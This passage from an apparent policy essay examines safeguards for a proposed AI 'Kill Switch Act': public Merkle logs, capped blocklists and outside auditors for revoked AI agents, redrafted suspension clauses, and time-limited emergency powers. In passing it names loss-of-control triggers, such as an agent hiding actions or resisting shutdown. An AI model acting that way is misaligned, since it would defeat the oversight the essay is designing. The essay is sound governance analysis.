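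**Delayed notice.** Under Apple's plan, a user whose innocent photographs matched by mistake might never have learned that an employee had looked at them. The protocol ensures that such users find out, after a delay that leaves time for an investigation. A service has little reason to admit its mistakes, so notice should not depend on its goodwill. The rules could require the service to prove, after 90 days, that each upload did not match. A user who received no proof would know that something had matched.

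These checks have no track record. Apple abandoned its plan in December 2022, and the prototype code last changed that month. The researchers also say that technology alone cannot settle whether to trust a list. A valid signature shows that an organisation approved an entry, not that it opened the file or resisted a government's pressure. Few designers have attempted even this much. Scheffler and Mayer found 82 works in which users had to rely on a promise or on information held by the service. About half mentioned transparency, but only four proposed a concrete way to provide it.

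### Logs, caps and revoked agents

A service could still show different lists to people in different countries. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023), a design from Google, addresses this by having suppliers sign their entries and devices ignore entries that lack enough signatures. The service also records a fingerprint of the whole list in a public log that it can only add to.

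The log is a Merkle tree, in which software hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. Altering any old record changes that final value, so users who compare it can tell whether they have the same history. Proving that one record is in a log of about a million takes 20 hashes. If a government forced a company to expand its list, the company would have to expand it for every user, and the change would appear in the log.

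Similar logs have caught misconduct. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and in September 2015 Google found in public logs that Symantec, a security company, had issued one for google.com without permission. But anyone could read that entry and recognise it as wrong. If a list's entries were disguised, outsiders could see that the list had changed but not what had been added or removed.

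Thomas and colleagues designed their system for messages, links and files, so applying it to agents is an inference. Agents are easier in some respects. An agent's credential is an exact string, so near-copies are not a problem. The evidence is also easier to review. According to Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021), technology companies may not legally store the abuse images on NCMEC's list, which leaves few organisations able to approve entries. Many more could legally read an agent's activity records.

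| Check | How well it would carry over to a list of revoked agents |
|---|---|
| Approval by named groups | Well. The groups could read the activity records before signing |
| Proof of absence | Partly. It would show that one credential is not listed, but an agent may have several |
| Delayed notice | Partly. Owners can see that an agent has stopped, so what they need is the reason. Notice matters more when a supplier only slows an agent down |
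| Public log | Well. It would record when each entry appeared and show every service the same list |
| Cap on entries | Well. Widening the list past the cap would need an open decision |

Scheffler and Mayer describe a scheme by Bartusek and colleagues that lets everyone verify that a secret list has no more than a set number of entries. If a law capped government-ordered suspensions at 500, for example, officials could not extend them to ordinary fraud without asking for a higher cap. The law would also need a quick way to raise the cap, because a botnet of 10,000 agents would exceed it.

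Much of the secrecy might be unnecessary. Issuers of web certificates already publish lists of revoked certificates, often with reasons. A list of suspended customers is more sensitive, and disguising it would let a service check the agents that come to it without reading the rest of the list. None of this cryptography helps with shutting down a whole model, which involves one order and no list.

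### Separate lists and credentials

Separate lists let a company accept one purpose without accepting the rest. A bank could refuse agents on a fraud list, while a publishing site could check only a list of agents that break into computers. Each list would have its own signing key, and software that recognised only the break-in key would reject an entry signed with another. Separate lists also limit participants, because a company that joins one list has not joined the others.

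Separate credentials limit how much a cutoff stops. If an agent uses one credential for payments and another for email, a bank can revoke the payment credential after a suspicious transfer and leave the agent able to answer messages. Suspending the agent's account with the model's developer would stop both payments and email.

The child-abuse lists stayed the same when companies created separate lists for terrorist content and intimate images, but the total amount of blocking grew. Companies also have reasons to merge lists, since each one costs money to maintain and a customer banned for fraud may look like a bad risk for everything else.

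### Published counts

A yearly count can reveal any of the four kinds of widening, depending on what it includes. Counts by category would show changes in purpose, and counts by requester would show whether a voluntary channel had come to carry mostly government demands. GIFCT publishes its hashes by category but not by requester, and the Kill Switch Act does not require any counts to be published.

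Counting only the orders can mislead readers. The June order against Anthropic would have counted as one, although it cut off every user of two models. A useful report would also give the number of people affected, how long each cutoff lasted and how many were reversed on review. Some companies might not want rivals to know how many customers they suspend. Scheffler and Mayer suggest privacy-preserving ways of measuring moderation systems, and similar methods could add up several companies' figures without revealing any one company's.

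Publishing figures does not stop function creep on its own, as the yearly reports on delayed-notice warrants showed. Legislators could have made more use of those figures if the power had had an expiry date. Counts also depend on honest labels. If an official records an ordinary fraud as "loss of control", the table will wrongly suggest that the law is being used as its supporters promised.

### An outside auditor

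An auditor who can read the underlying records can catch false labels. Thomas and colleagues describe two kinds of auditor. A privileged auditor sees the whole list and the original material, and can check whether entries belong there. An unprivileged auditor, such as a journalist or a judge, sees only what an affected user hands over and checks the complaint against public information. A cutoff needs both, because random sampling by a privileged auditor finds errors that nobody complained about, and a user whose agent is suspended shouldn't have to wait for next year's sample to have a complaint checked.

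The audit in the Kill Switch Act would check only that the company had obeyed. A better audit would check whether the incident met the definition and whether the response was proportionate, which would help limit both the purposes and the consequences of a cutoff. The auditor would need the agent's records from before and after the cutoff, so a company would have to preserve them as soon as it suspended an account.

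NCMEC's audit and the IWF's inspections show that outsiders can examine sensitive material safely. They are weaker evidence that audits prevent creep, because both organisations already had narrow rules. An auditor who applied the Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control literally would have to approve a cutoff over unwanted refunds.

A promised audit may also never happen. Douek observes that plans for cooperation between platforms often include outside oversight at first, when people are paying most attention to free speech, but that this oversight had not materialised in practice. Legislators could prevent this by withholding the cutoff power until the auditor has started work.

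### Two clauses of the Kill Switch Act, redrafted

The account-suspension clause in the U.S. House of Representatives bill covers any account, user or "use pattern" that poses a risk of a covered incident, or of a violation of law or of the company's terms. An emergency order can draw on the same clause. It could instead read:

> The Secretary may order a company to suspend a named account, or several accounts that evidence ties to one controller, if the evidence shows a serious risk of a covered incident, an attack on critical infrastructure, or help in making a weapon of mass destruction. The order must be in writing and state the evidence. It ends after 14 days unless a court extends it. The company must give the account holder the reasons within 72 hours unless the court allows a longer delay.

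This clause limits suspension orders to a fixed list of reasons, sets an expiry date and involves a court. As before, the secretary could issue an order only after a covered incident. Companies could still ban people under their own terms, because the clause limits only what the law requires and what officials can order.

The redraft covers fewer cases. After an incident, officials could not use the order to suspend people running ordinary frauds, so victims would depend on the company or on existing criminal law. Dropping "use pattern" matters more in the first hours of an attack, when investigators may know the technique but not the accounts. The original clause would let the secretary order a company to block everyone using that technique. Under the redraft, officials would have to wait until investigators identified the accounts, or order something broader, such as restricting the whole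 model.

Gathering evidence also takes time. Anthropic says its Chinese rivals used about 24,000 accounts to copy Claude. If an attacker had that many, and each needed five minutes of paperwork, one official would need 2,000 hours to process them. Officials could avoid most of that delay by treating accounts with the same controller as a group, but only after somebody has shown that the accounts are linked.

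The other provision lets the secretary redefine the covered companies and systems every year. Its list of considerations includes the need to reach companies that could advance AI's capabilities in cybersecurity or in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear fields, and it ends with whatever else the secretary finds relevant. A tighter version might be:

> Each year the Secretary shall adjust the dollar thresholds for changes in prices and in no other way. Any other change to the definitions takes effect when Congress approves it by joint resolution. Until Congress votes, the Secretary may cover a named system once, for up to 90 days, after publishing the reasons.

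The price adjustment would usefully keep the same systems covered as computing prices fall. The bill covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If those prices fell by 30% a year, computing that costs $150 million today would cost $105 million in a year and $73.5 million in two, so a system that needs it would drop out of the law without having changed. Lowering the threshold to $70 million and then $49 million would keep the system covered, and the secretary would have no discretion over the change.

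The adjustment would not account for better training methods. If a developer learned to build an equally capable system with a tenth of the computing, the system could escape the law until Congress acted. The Kill Switch Act itself was still in committee four months after its introduction, so the 90 days could easily run out before a vote. A longer period would reduce that risk but let one official, acting alone, extend the law for longer.

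Congress can already overturn a department's rules, but a president who supports a rule can veto the attempt. Requiring Congress's approval in advance means those who want to widen the law have to find the votes.

### The emergency nobody listed

The strongest objection to all these limits is that a future emergency may not match any trigger. For example, thousands of agents working for different customers might each follow instructions to move savings out of a bank that looks unsafe. Together they could cause a bank run, yet no agent would have hidden anything, resisted shutdown or pursued a goal its operator did not intend. GIFCT's original rule did not cover the Christchurch attack either, and the companies had to make an exception on the day.

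When an emergency isn't on the list, officials can either do nothing or stretch another law to cover it. Defenders of narrow triggers usually propose a short emergency power that covers unlisted dangers and expires unless renewed. The 2010 cybersecurity bill set the period at 30 days and let the president renew it.

The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so a 30-day power would have covered all of it without approval from anyone outside the administration. A seven-day power would have required outside approval on the seventh day and again on the fourteenth. If a court or a panel had to approve each renewal, officials would have had to produce the details missing from their letter to Anthropic.

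A week may be too short to understand a new kind of failure, and judges with little evidence might let a dangerous system restart. They could reduce that risk by restoring only some access, such as for existing business customers, while the investigation continued. A week without a product can also drive customers away for good, even if the government turns out to be wrong.

An emergency power can become routine. GIFCT turned its exception for Christchurch into a standing procedure within about a month, and Congress never ended the Iran emergency. To prevent this, a law could let officials use the power only once for each kind of danger and require them to ask the legislature for a new trigger if they expected to need it again. But a second bank run might come before the legislature voted, and officials would again have to choose between waiting and stretching another law.
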